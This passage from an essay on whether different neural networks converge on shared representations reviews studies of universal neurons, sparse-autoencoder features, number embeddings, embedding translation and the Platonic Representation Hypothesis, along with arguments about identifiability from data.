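The baseline ρ̄ comes from the same calculation after randomly mixing the other model's units together. A unit with a real counterpart in the other model should correlate with it better than with any of these mixtures. Gurnee and colleagues called a unit universal if its excess over the baseline was above 0.5, though they admit that there is no principled way to choose this threshold. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 units (about 1.3 per cent) passed. The figure was similar for Pythia-160M, a model from another family, and 4.2 per cent for the small GPT-2.

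The units that passed were mostly easy to interpret. The most common kind responded to a single word or part of a word, and 18 of the 26 letters had their own unit. Others responded to the previous token, position in the text, grammatical properties such as negation, subjects such as medicine, or places in Canada or Japan. A unit with a close match in one model usually had a match about as good in all the others. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2 (2025)*, which followed five models through training, reports that over 80 per cent of universal units remained universal at later stages, and that switching them off made the models' predictions significantly worse.

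Still, nearly 99 per cent of the units in the medium-sized model had no such counterpart. A network can represent more features than it has units by spreading each feature over many units. One unit may then respond to several unrelated things, and two networks could have identical features but spread them differently. The low number of matches is therefore weaker evidence against Premise 1 than it would be if features and units were the same thing. Gurnee and colleagues take it as further evidence that single units are the wrong thing to study.

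### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to separate the features mixed together in the first. It takes a vector x from one layer of a language model, converts it into a much longer list h, and then tries to rebuild x from h:

h = σ(Wx + b), x̂ = W′h

Here W and W′ are tables of weights, b is a list of adjustable numbers, and σ is a simple function that can set entries to zero. Training reduces the error ‖x − x̂‖² while forcing most entries of h to be zero for any input. The autoencoder therefore describes each vector as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Each entry of h is a candidate feature, and researchers interpret it by reading the text that activates it.

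Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used such dictionaries to compare language models. They paired each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activity correlated most strongly with it over the same text, and compared how the paired features were arranged in each dictionary. Between middle layers of two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, a measure related to PWCCA gave 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairs. RSA, which compares the distances between features, gave only 0.195, though random pairs scored close to zero. Groups of related features often matched well. Features for emotion words in two Pythia models scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. Features for countries scored 0.72 in the same models, but in two Gemma models they scored 0.39, which wasn't reliably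 better than shuffled pairs.

These scores cover only the pairs left after filtering, typically about 20 per cent of the total, and 7 per cent in a comparison of two Llama models. The filters removed pairs that responded mainly to spaces and punctuation, pairs whose most activating tokens shared no keyword, and cases where several features shared a partner. Lan and colleagues say that removing the first group greatly raised the scores. Their evidence supports their claim that some parts of the feature spaces are similar, but it doesn't show that most features recur.

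A feature found in only one of two models may still be present in the other, because autoencoders disagree even about a single network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same layer of the same model with the same data, changing only the autoencoder's seed. They counted a feature as shared if its input weights and its output weights both matched it to the same feature in the other autoencoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) Only 42 per cent of features were shared for Pythia-160M and 30 per cent for the larger Llama 3 8B. With nine autoencoders on the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Many of these unmatched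 features had clear interpretations, so they weren't all noise.

The type of autoencoder makes a large difference. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and a different design, found over 90 per cent of features in common. At the other extreme, *How Pruning Reshapes Features (2026)*, which counts only features that are each other's nearest match, reports 1.1 to 3.9 per cent. All of these figures come from comparing a network with itself, where the true agreement is perfect, so a low rate of matching between two networks is weak evidence that they differ.

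Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer an explanation of why autoencoders trained from different seeds learn different features. Features that reappear under a new seed carry most of the information needed to rebuild the vectors and predict the text. The unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare details of wording, but together they cover a reproducible subspace that each autoencoder divides up differently. If that's right, some of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing individual features instead of the subspace they cover. It also counts against the idea that the data determine one correct set of features for each subspace.

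### Numbers with a cycle of ten

Researchers can avoid autoencoders by choosing a subject whose structure they already know. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, studied the numbers from 0 to 999, each of which was a single token in the models they trained. A language model stores a vector v(n) for each number n. If part of that vector rises and falls regularly as n increases, a Fourier transform will pick out the length of the cycle:

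F(ν) = (1/√N) Σ v(n) · e^(−2πiνn)

N is the count of numbers, here 1,000. A peak in the magnitude of F at ν = 1/T means that the vectors contain a pattern that repeats every T numbers.

Fu and colleagues found peaks at 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained system they examined. These included transformers, the design behind most current language models, as well as several models with other designs and older word-embedding methods that learn very differently. However, a plain table of how often each number occurs in the training text has the same peaks, and no network is involved in making it, so the agreement between systems is weaker evidence for universality than it seems.

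As a stricter test, the researchers trained a linear classifier to take the vector for a number n and predict the remainder when n is divided by T. For T = 10 the remainder is the last digit, and for T = 2 it shows whether the number is odd or even. A score of 0 means the classifier does no better than guessing, and 1 means it is always correct. Among models of about 300 million parameters trained on the same text, a transformer scored 0.85 for last digits, or about 87 per cent correct. Gated DeltaNet, which has a different design, scored 0.78. An LSTM, an older design, scored no better than chance, even though its peak at 10 was larger than the transformer's.

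A small example, modeled on one in Fu and colleagues' proof, shows how this can happen. Suppose a network represents each number from 0 to 99 by its last digit plus B times its tens digit. If B is 0.01, then 37 becomes 7.03 and 46 becomes 6.04, and the last digit is easy to recover. If B is 1, then 37, 46 and 55 all become 10, and the best guess at the last digit is right for only 19 of the 100 numbers. In both cases the average value for numbers ending in 7 is one higher than for numbers ending in 6, and the strength of the ten-cycle depends only on such averages. The peak is therefore the same whether or not the last digit can be recovered.

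Fu and colleagues then varied one factor at a time. When they replaced every number in the text with one drawn at random by overall frequency, the peaks remained but the readable digits vanished. When they moved runs of numbers into unrelated passages, the last-digit score fell from 0.85 to 0.29. The transformer scored 0.85 with one learning rule and 0.72 with another, while a third design, Mamba-2, scored higher with the second. After they added residual connections, which let information skip over layers, the LSTM learned the structure it had missed.

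The deeper agreement is robust when the data, design and learning rule are suitable. In models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 could be read almost perfectly. But readings of remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9 stayed close to chance in the models trained on text, so these networks share something like the concept EVEN but not MULTIPLE OF THREE.

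Models trained only on addition all learned the same structure when the sums involved numbers of up to nine digits, which the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) split into groups of three. Each group has to wrap around at 1,000, which makes remainders useful. When every number and sum fitted into one token, nothing had to wrap around, and what the network learned varied with the seed and the learning rule. Switching to base 15 produced cycles of 3, 5 and 15 instead. Convergence on the tens and fives therefore depends on how people write numbers as well as on arithmetic.

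### Translation without a dictionary

The strongest evidence for Premise 1 in text comes from *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tackles a much larger version of the task that Goldstone and Rogosky gave their matching algorithm. Jha, Zhang and colleagues worked with text-embedding models, which turn each passage into one vector so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. They wanted to convert one model's vectors into another's without using any passage that both models had processed.

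Vec2vec takes a million vectors from each of two models, computed from separate sets of passages, and trains a translator to map both sets into a shared space and out again. A second network is trained to distinguish converted vectors from genuine ones, and the translator is adjusted until that network can't tell them apart. Three further constraints stop the translator from producing vectors that look genuine but don't match the original passage. A vector that goes into the shared space and back to its own model should return nearly unchanged, and so should one that goes to the other model and back. Conversion should also preserve the distances between passages. When the researchers removed individual parts of the method, the translator failed to match passages.

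To test the result, they converted the vectors of new passages and checked whether each was closest to the other model's vector for the same passage, out of 8,192 candidates. For models built on different underlying networks, the match was correct 82 to 100 per cent of the time, compared with zero without conversion. This is a considerable advance on Goldstone and Rogosky's algorithm, which needed one system to be almost an exact copy of the other. The result also means the geometry of these embeddings is irregular enough to avoid the problem of the coloured square, in which red and green could trade places.

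Some of the successes are weaker evidence than others. Three of the models, GTE, E5 and Stella, are built on BERT, and between any two of them the unconverted vectors already matched their counterparts at least 99 per cent of the time. Networks with unrelated starting weights wouldn't line up unit for unit like this, so these models presumably got their weights from the same earlier model. The training of vec2vec is also unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. This is reasonable for showing that a translation exists, but it makes finding one look easier than it is.

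The translator was trained on questions and answers from Wikipedia. For pairs of models with different underlying networks, it still worked well on tweets in most cases, but its success rate on medical records fell to between 1 and 60 per cent. Even 1 per cent is far above chance with 8,192 candidates, and the low rates may be due to the translator rather than the models. But medical records presumably resemble one another much more than random Wikipedia passages do, so picking out the right one requires the models to agree on finer distinctions.

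### Keeping track of mismatches

Researchers may notice matches more readily than mismatches, because they name features that recur, such as curve detectors, but usually not units without a counterpart. The evidence for such a bias is indirect. Lan and colleagues' filters and Jha and colleagues' choice of the best attempt both favour agreement, although both papers disclose these choices. Fu and colleagues criticise earlier work that inferred arithmetical structure from Fourier peaks alone, a test by which the LSTM would have counted as a match.

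Other researchers had reported good matches between autoencoders on neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, using autoencoders from a public collection. Google DeepMind's interpretability team later told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in the collection had started from the same seed, so the matches probably depended on that. Lan and colleagues took their Gemma 2 autoencoders from the same collection. The two networks they compared use vectors of different lengths, so the shared seed may not have improved the matches in the same way, but it would be better to repeat the comparison with independent seeds.

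Comparisons can also understate the agreement between networks, since an unstable autoencoder can make identical networks look different. The most informative studies fix a criterion, apply it to every unit or feature, and report how many fail, as Gurnee and colleagues did.

### Simple features and abstract ones

If networks shared only edge and curve detectors, Premise 1 would be of little use against nativism, since nativists and empiricists both accept basic sensory representations. Image classifiers partly fit this pattern. Their best-known universal features are simple, and Mehrer and colleagues found that agreement between networks declined in deeper layers.

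In language models, Lan and colleagues found the best agreement in the middle layers, where features for subjects such as emotions and the calendar matched well. They found no reliable similarity involving the first layer of any model they compared. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* reports that universal units became more common during training, especially in deeper layers. The unstable features that Gerasimov and colleagues describe are mostly superficial. But the most common universal units in GPT-2 respond to single words, so abstract features are not clearly more likely than simple ones to recur across models.

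Similarity between networks seems to depend more on how fine a distinction is than on how abstract it is. Mehrer and colleagues' networks arranged categories similarly but individual photographs differently, and autoencoders recover the same subspaces but divide them differently. Premise 1 is therefore plausible for broad distinctions, such as animals versus vehicles, but much less so for finer ones. Two networks could represent cats in the same position relative to lorries but differ in which cats they represent as alike. A concept such as TABBY might then be easy to add to one network and hard to add to the other.

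In the photograph experiments, people chose the ten broad categories, and the networks only had to arrange them. The language models had no such labels, so their shared features for emotions and months are better evidence that a learner can find a category without being given it, although the training text already contained words for all of these.

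## Agreement between image and text models: the Platonic representation hypothesis

The last section compared image networks only with other image networks, and text networks only with other text networks. Premise 1 would have much better support if a network that has only processed images agreed with one that has only processed text, because their inputs don't even share a format.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that image and text models represent the world in similar ways, and more so as the models improve. They claim that networks with different training goals and different kinds of data "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". They mean a model of how probable events in the world are, separately and together. A photograph and its caption both record such an event, so a network trained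 on enough of either should arrive at much the same model. The name alludes to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things.

The hypothesis is that capable networks come to represent things alike, and that the representation they arrive at reflects reality. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues called the first claim the Anna Karenina scenario, after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike. Huh and colleagues' two main experiments measure agreement between networks, so they directly test only the first claim.

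### Seventy-eight vision models

In their first experiment, Huh and colleagues ran 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places from the Places-365 dataset and compared the models using the mutual nearest-neighbour score with k = 10. They also tested each model on 19 other image-classification tasks, counting a task as solved if the model reached 80 per cent of the best model's performance. Models that solved many tasks agreed with one another more than models that solved few did.

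The make-up of the group weakens this evidence. Forty-nine of the 78 were small networks of one design, each trained on a different image collection, and many of those collections were synthetic. Another eleven were larger networks trained in a similar way, and one was untrained. The remaining 17 were vision transformers from a handful of well-known families. A network trained only on synthetic images will probably perform badly on ordinary photographs and also represent them in an unusual way. So the weak models may have disagreed because their training data differed so much, and the strong models' agreement may be partly due to their more similar data.

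### Pictures and their captions

The second experiment used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. A vision model processed only the images, and a language model processed only the captions. Huh and colleagues used the same neighbour score as before to compare each image's neighbours in the vision model with its caption's neighbours in the language model. They did this for every pair of layers and kept the highest score.

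The language models came from three families, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA, in various sizes. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the vision models, and the relation was roughly linear. Better vision models also agreed more with language models. CLIP, a vision model from OpenAI, had the highest agreement, but it had learned by matching images to captions, so its scores aren't evidence of independent convergence. DINOv2, which Meta trained on images without labels or text, is a better test.

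The best score was only 0.16, meaning that an item's ten nearest images and ten nearest captions had 1.6 items in common on average, about sixteen times the number expected by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap to 1 is noise or a sign of major differences.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" reports that the researchers first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend, even among models trained on the same kind of data. They argue that CKA is too strict because it counts the similarity of every pair of inputs, and the exact similarity between a model's representations of an orange and Bill Gates may not matter. This is reasonable, but they settled on the nearest-neighbour measure after CKA had given a less favourable result. The trend under that measure became clearer as they reduced the number of neighbours.

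Huh and colleagues also expect a limit on agreement, because images and text don't carry the same information. A reviewer gave them the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to convey in an image. To test how much missing information matters, they had a language model shorten very detailed image descriptions to various lengths. Longer captions gave higher agreement, so short captions may explain some of the gap in the Wikipedia experiment.

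In a small study of colour, Huh and colleagues derived one arrangement of colours from how often each pair of colours occurs in nearby pixels of photographs, and others from the vectors that language models give to 20 colour words. Both kinds roughly resembled the arrangement that matches human perception. They rotated and flipped each arrangement to fit the human one and judged the match by eye, so the result is only suggestive.

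### Scores that grow with the model

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why larger models can appear to agree more than smaller ones when they don't.

Width, the number of units in a layer, can inflate CKA. Suppose two networks give every item a vector of random numbers. If there are many more units than items, these vectors are nearly at right angles, so each item is similar to itself and to almost nothing else. Both networks' similarity tables then have large numbers along the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so their CKA is high. For two such networks with d units and n items, the expected CKA is about d/(n + d). That is 0.5 with one unit per item and 0.89 with eight, the ratio for the widest models in the Wikipedia experiment. Trained networks use their units less evenly, so the inflation is smaller, but it still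 tends to increase with width. The neighbour score is mostly unaffected, since its chance level depends only on k and n.

Network depth can also inflate the agreement score. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a language model corresponds to which layer of a vision model, so researchers compare every pair and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, and two 40-layer networks have 1,600. The highest of 1,600 scores will usually exceed the highest of 144, even if every score is due to chance.

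To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues use a shuffling test:

1. Score every pair of layers with the images and captions correctly matched, and keep the highest score, T.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image goes with a random one, using the same shuffle for every layer.
3. Score every pair of layers again and keep the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for instance 200.
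5. Sort all 201 scores, including T, from lowest to highest, and take the 191st as the threshold τ. About 95 per cent of the scores are at or below it.
6. Compute the calibrated score, max[(T − τ)/(1 − τ), 0].

Shuffling removes only the connection between each image and its caption, and leaves the width, the depth and every vector unchanged. Any score that remains after shuffling is therefore an artefact. If CKA gives 0.60 and the threshold is 0.50, the calibrated score is 0.10/0.50 = 0.20. If a neighbour score is 0.16 and its threshold is 0.02, the calibrated score is 0.14/0.98, or about 0.14, so it hardly changes. Taking the highest score again after each shuffle lets the test correct for the search through layers as well as for width. When Gröger and colleagues increased the number of layers from 2 to 128 in trials on pure noise, the raw CKA scores rose but the calibrated ones did not.

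Gröger and colleagues then repeated the Wikipedia experiment with 204 pairs of language and vision models. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for the neighbour score it stayed near 0.85. Despite the remaining correlation of 0.45, they found no systematic rise in calibrated CKA with model size. A version of CKA that counts only items close together showed no agreement after calibration, so the models agreed about which items are neighbours but not about how near they are.

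Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods. This is a weaker version of the Platonic hypothesis, because networks that agree on every distance must also agree on neighbours, but they can agree on neighbours without agreeing on every distance. Tests of video models against language models gave the same pattern, though only the larger video models showed a clear trend.

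### Fifteen million items

Whether "local" agreement between the models means agreement about fine detail depends on how many items there are to choose from. In a collection of 1,024 Wikipedia images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. It will then be the nearest neighbour in both models, even if one groups cars by shape and the other by make. With a million images, the nearest neighbour in the vision model may be a car photographed from the same angle, while in the language model it may be a caption about the same make of car.

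Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by drawing the neighbours from a larger set. They kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items as the starting points and mainly compared DINOv2 with a small OpenLLaMA model. With k = 10, the score fell from 0.135 on the original set to 0.008 on a set of 15 million. With k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 after the same enlargement. One of those pairs was two sizes of OpenLLaMA, an easy case, but another was DINOv2 and CLIP, which were trained quite differently.

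The score stayed about the same when Koepke and colleagues kept k at one hundredth of the total as the collection grew. A simple calculation shows how both results can be true. Suppose two networks sort the 1,024 items into the same fourteen or so groups of about 75, and each then orders the items within a group at random. An item has 74 others in its group, and each network picks ten of them as neighbours, so the expected score is 10/74, or 0.135, which is what DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA scored. With 15 million items and k still at ten, each group has over a million members, and the two networks' picks will almost never overlap. If k is instead a hundredth of the collection, the expected score is about 0.14 for a collection of any size.

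So two models could score 0.135 by agreeing only on how to sort Wikipedia's images into fourteen kinds. The real models may agree on more than this, because their measured score on 15 million items was 0.008, hundreds of times higher than the 0.00001 or so that such sorting alone would produce. However, when Koepke and colleagues looked at examples of the matches that survived in large collections, most were near-duplicates that their filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped slightly differently.

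Koepke and colleagues interpret the Aristotelian result the same way. Gröger and colleagues used k = 10 on about a thousand items, so each "local" neighbourhood was one hundredth of the collection, which is still a broad category. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the local agreement, which survived calibration, and the global agreement, which didn't, both reflect the same coarse overlap. If they are right, the Aristotelian hypothesis is true of neighbourhoods of a certain size, but it isn't evidence of shared detail.

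The link between language ability and agreement also depends on k. On a million items with k = 10, better language models no longer agreed more with DINOv2, but the trend returned when k was a hundredth of the collection. Koepke and colleagues then went back to the original 1,024 items and added recent language models, for a total of 55. When they ranked the models by tests of reasoning and knowledge, agreement levelled off. A straight line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement less well than the newer models' average did. The trend partly continued when they ranked the models by text prediction or by a test of common sense. They compared the language models only with versions of DINOv2, so agreement might level off at a higher value with a better vision model.

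Some of the fall in scores comes from the measure, because an image can have many good captions and a caption can fit many images. When Koepke and colleagues added several synthetic images for each caption, or several captions for each image, the neighbour score dropped, even though they counted any version of the right item as a match. An image's neighbour was often another image with the same caption, while the caption's neighbour was still a caption for something else. A low score in a large and untidy collection can reflect uneven numbers of images and captions as well as disagreement between the models.

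The enlargement test also can't show whether the missing agreement is due to captions with too little detail. To test this, Koepke and colleagues used Google's Gemini to write descriptions of up to 500 words for images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. If the language models had merely lacked information, longer descriptions should have closed the gap. Agreement between the language and vision models rose at first but levelled off somewhere between 100 and 250 words, well below the agreement between two vision models. Language models agreed closely with one another at every length, so the gap wasn't due to inconsistent representations of the text either.

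Most of the agreement between vision and language models was in a few broad contrasts. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three main directions along which the vectors vary, RSA between the two kinds of model was 0.75. It fell to 0.55 when they included the remaining directions, although these contained plenty of structure that each model represented consistently.

They conclude that the models share coarse categories and organize the details differently. The agreement they measured is a little stronger than that suggests. Within a single ImageNet class, RSA between vision and language models reached 77 to 85 per cent of the level between vision models, compared with 51 to 58 per cent for all the images together. So a language model given a detailed description of each picture recovers a fair amount of the similarity structure that vision models find among pictures of the same kind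 of thing. Some of the "coarse" categories are also quite narrow, since the classes include many breeds of dog. For class averages, RSA was 0.79 between vision and language models, and the lowest figure between two vision models was 0.94. However, the descriptions presumably often named the breed, which would have given the language models much of the classification.

### Neighbours, distances and attributes

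Three other papers from 2026 dispute what kind of structure the models have in common. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once, because the neighbour score is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, the paper uses a global measure that ignores distances, based on the minimum spanning tree. This is the set of links with the smallest total length that joins all the items together. For n items it has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

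On the same kind of test with 204 pairs of models, tree agreement rose with model size much as neighbour agreement did, and both survived calibration. Then You and colleagues added a penalty for shared links whose lengths differ between the two models:

weight = exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / t)

D₁ and D₂ are the link's scaled lengths in the two models, and t sets how much difference the score tolerates. If one length is 10 per cent greater than the other, the link keeps 91 per cent of its value at t = 1, 39 per cent at t = 0.1, and almost none at t = 0.01. Any imperfect match must therefore score lower as t shrinks, and at t = 0.01 under 6 per cent of the original agreement remained for both neighbours and trees. More informatively, the trend with model size also flattened, so larger models were not clearly better at agreeing on distances. The same pattern held for 143 pairs of video and text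 models. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart they are.

The global half of that conclusion is doubtful. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, note that a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the image–text pairs they studied, these links made up about 88 per cent of the links the two trees shared. The tree score is therefore mostly the neighbour score with k = 1, which would explain why You and colleagues found a correlation of 0.968 between tree agreement and neighbour agreement. The trees also shared more of the other links than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this number increases with model size.

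Shi and colleagues also reopen the question of global convergence, which Gröger and colleagues seemed to have settled. The threshold in the shuffling test comes from the best score over all layers, and it tends to be higher for models that spread their activity over more directions. Calibration can therefore lower the scores of large models more than those of small ones. In the first LLaMA family, it turned a rising trend in CKA (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85). When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, halfway through the language model or at its end, calibration didn't reverse the trend. These results weaken the case against global convergence, though they don't amount to a case for it.

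They make a similar point about the enlarged collections. As a collection grows, the ten nearest items lie closer together, and even a small discrepancy between two models is enough to replace them. At least part of the fall from 0.135 to 0.008 is therefore an effect of scale. Koepke and colleagues also describe the larger collections as a finer test, so this is a weaker objection to them than it may seem. Scores for same-modality pairs fell much less on those collections, so the discrepancy between image and text models must be larger than the one between two vision models. But the low score doesn't cancel the agreement found on 1,024 items, because the two scores measure agreement at different distances.

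Shi and colleagues propose ranking the measures by strength. One measure is stronger than another if any two models that pass the first must also pass the second. Full agreement on distances, which the Platonic hypothesis implies, is at the top, and the neighbour overlap that Huh and colleagues reported as evidence is near the bottom. On this view, much of the dispute arises because researchers applied tests of different strength and then compared their conclusions.

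This leaves the question of why two models would agree on neighbours and not on distances. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest that a model represents an object as a sum of its attributes:

vector = A(z ⊙ m) + noise

Here z is a list of ones and zeros marking which attributes the object has, m lists the strength of each attribute in the model, ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry, and A is the model's table of directions, one for each attribute. The list z depends only on the object, while m and A vary from model to model. For example, a vision model and a language model might both represent a fire engine as red, large and a vehicle, with red strongest in the vision model and vehicle strongest in the language model. A red lorry has all three attributes, so it will tend to be near the fire engine in both models, but its distance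 from the fire engine and from everything else will vary with the strengths.

One test of the idea used sparse autoencoders trained on various image, text and mixed models. It compared neighbours in the resulting lists of features instead of the original vectors. Agreement usually rose, especially between models of different kinds of data. Subtracting each model's average vector raised agreement for every pair. Among text models, agreement was higher for common words than for rare ones, and the shortfall was roughly proportional to 1/√f, where f is the word's frequency. Random error shrinks with sample size in the same way, so the models may disagree about rare words simply because they have had too few examples.

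This fits the argument from convergence well because it traces both agreement and disagreement to the data. But the evidence for the attributes is indirect. Autoencoders trained on the same model often find different features, and higher agreement after this processing doesn't show that z is a real list of attributes that every model detects. The largest models in the study had four billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading language models have.

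### Which concepts, and between which networks

On a more favourable reading of these results, the low scores matter less than the fact that a simple map between vision and language models exists at all, and some common principle of organization probably explains it. Comparisons of internal structure and attempts at translation are very different methods, and both find a correspondence between kinds of data that survives controls for how researchers process the vectors. Huh and colleagues cite work by Merullo and colleagues, who joined a vision model to a language model with a single linear map. The combined model could caption pictures and answer questions about them.

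The shuffling test supports part of the favourable reading. In You and colleagues' tests, all 204 image–text pairs agreed on neighbours more than shuffled pairs did, so the correspondence is real. A successful learned map is weaker evidence, because stitching can work even when one side is clustered noise. But the results from larger collections are evidence against a detailed correspondence.

How strong Premise 1 can be therefore depends on which networks are compared. Two capable vision models, or two capable language models, often agree on fairly fine distinctions, even when there are millions of items to choose from. A vision model and a language model agree mainly on broad groupings. They agree on more when the descriptions are long, but still less than two vision models do. They agree only weakly on distances, and it isn't clear that this agreement improves as models grow.

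The experiments also used only things that people photograph and write captions for, so they are evidence about concepts such as ANIMAL, VEHICLE and perhaps SPANIEL. They provide almost no evidence about FREEDOM OF SPEECH, or about concepts such as CAUSE that apply to every picture and so don't sort pictures into groups. The results for common and rare words suggest that agreement is better for familiar things than for obscure ones.

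Even with these limits, Premise 1 describes something that needs explaining. A language model trained without images groups the contents of photographs in much the same broad way as a vision model trained without text. But the argument concludes that the world fixes which concepts a learner acquires, and a few shared groupings leave open whether this is true of most concepts.

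## Whether data alone can determine a representation

Differences between networks can't explain what the networks share (premise 2), but the data can explain it only if data can determine how a learner represents things. Statisticians call a representation identifiable if the data and a stated set of assumptions leave only one possibility, apart from permitted changes such as rotating all the vectors together. Researchers have proved that representations are identifiable under some assumptions and not under others.

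### Similarity from co-occurrence

Huh and colleagues support the Platonic hypothesis with a derivation as well as experiments. They imagine a world of discrete events and a learner that receives pairs of observations. In some pairs, the observations were made close together in time, and in the rest they were picked independently at random. The learner has to judge which kind each pair is. It gives each observation x a vector f(x) and uses the product of two vectors to estimate the log odds that the pair occurred together. Engineers often use this method, called contrastive learning, to train image and text models without labels.

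The best possible estimate depends on how much more often two observations occur together than they would by chance. The standard measure of this is pointwise mutual information:

PMI(x, y) = ln [P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y))]

P(x, y) is the probability that a pair of neighbouring observations consists of x and y, in that order, and P(x) and P(y) are the probabilities of each by itself. PMI is zero for unrelated observations, positive for those that tend to occur together, and negative for those that tend not to. With enough data, successful training and a suitably smooth world, the learner ends up with

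f(x) · f(y) = PMI(x, y) + constant

The constant is the same for every pair, so it doesn't affect which pairs are more similar than others. The data therefore determine the learner's kernel, its whole table of similarities.

Suppose there are three events, a, b and c. Each occurs with itself with probability 0.2. The pair (a, b) has probability 0.1 in each order, and (a, c) and (b, c) each have probability 0.05 in each order. These nine probabilities add up to 1. The overall probability of a is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35, that of b is the same, and that of c is 0.30. So

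PMI(a, b) = ln [0.1 / (0.35 × 0.35)] ≈ −0.20
PMI(a, c) = ln [0.05 / (0.35 × 0.30)] ≈ −0.74

and the learner represents a as more similar to b than to c.

Suppose one learner receives a distinct picture of each event and another receives a distinct word for each. Replacing events one-to-one with pictures or words changes none of the probabilities, so both learners arrive at the same similarities. This is the best theoretical case for the Platonic hypothesis, because it explains how image and text models could agree without sharing any input.

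But suppose the language has only one word for both a and b. That word has an overall probability of 0.7 and occurs with c with probability 0.1 in each order, so its PMI with c is ln [0.1 / (0.7 × 0.3)], which is still −0.74. The text learner matches the image learner on how this pair of events relates to c, but it cannot distinguish a from b. The PMI stays the same only because a and b were equally related to c. Otherwise, the word's PMI would fall between theirs. Image and text models showed much the same pattern in the experiments, agreeing more on broad groupings than on detail.

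Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation strictly holds only when each observation corresponds to exactly one event, which isn't true of photographs and captions. They also present the PMI kernel as only one candidate for the representation networks are converging on.

Even in the idealized world, the data alone don't determine the representation. Someone has to choose how close in time two observations must be to count as occurring together. Umbrellas occur together with rain if the window is a minute, and also with sunshine if it is a week. Each choice gives different probabilities and therefore different similarities. The derivation also determines only the inner products of the vectors, which stay the same if all the vectors rotate together. So the data and the objective determine the geometry of the representation, but not what any single unit responds to.

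### More tasks and larger networks

Huh and colleagues also give two more general reasons for convergence. The first is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. A network that only has to separate animals from vehicles can arrange the animals in any way, but many of those arrangements fail if it also has to separate pets from wild animals and mammals from fish. The second is that large networks should agree more than small ones. If there is a best representation for some objective, two large networks can both reach it, whereas two small ones may be unable to and end up with different approximations.

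Both explanations are incomplete. Adding tasks reduces the number of suitable representations but does not guarantee that only one is left, and a larger network can also form more of the alternatives that fit the data equally well. Huh and colleagues recognise the second problem and respond that networks prefer simple solutions. But this preference is an inductive bias, so it is part of the endowment.

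Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, prove an exact version of the claim about tasks. Suppose a fruit has two properties, ripeness and sweetness, each on a numerical scale. A learner receives noisy readings of them, scrambled by an unknown one-to-one function, and must give the probability of "yes" for several yes-or-no questions. The answer to each question depends on which side of a straight line the fruit falls when ripeness is plotted against sweetness. They show that if there are at least as many questions as properties, and the lines run in enough different directions, any learner that gives the correct probabilities must encode an estimate of both properties in its internal state.

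This works because a probability contains information about distance. Suppose the learner's combined readings have a typical error of 0.1, and it gives an 84 per cent probability that ripeness is above zero. If the errors follow a bell curve, 84 per cent means its estimate of ripeness is one typical error above zero, or about 0.1. A probability of 98 per cent would mean an estimate of about 0.2. A second question, about sweetness, gives the other coordinate. Without noise, every correct answer would be 0 or 100 per cent and would contain no information about distance.

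The result holds for any kind of network and allows for small independent errors, which matter less as the number of tasks grows. But the researchers chose questions defined by straight lines in the space of ripeness and sweetness, so the tasks already contained these properties. Straight lines also remain straight if the space is rotated. A learner that encodes ripeness and sweetness also encodes their sum and difference, and the theorem doesn't make either pair more basic than the other.

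### Contravariance

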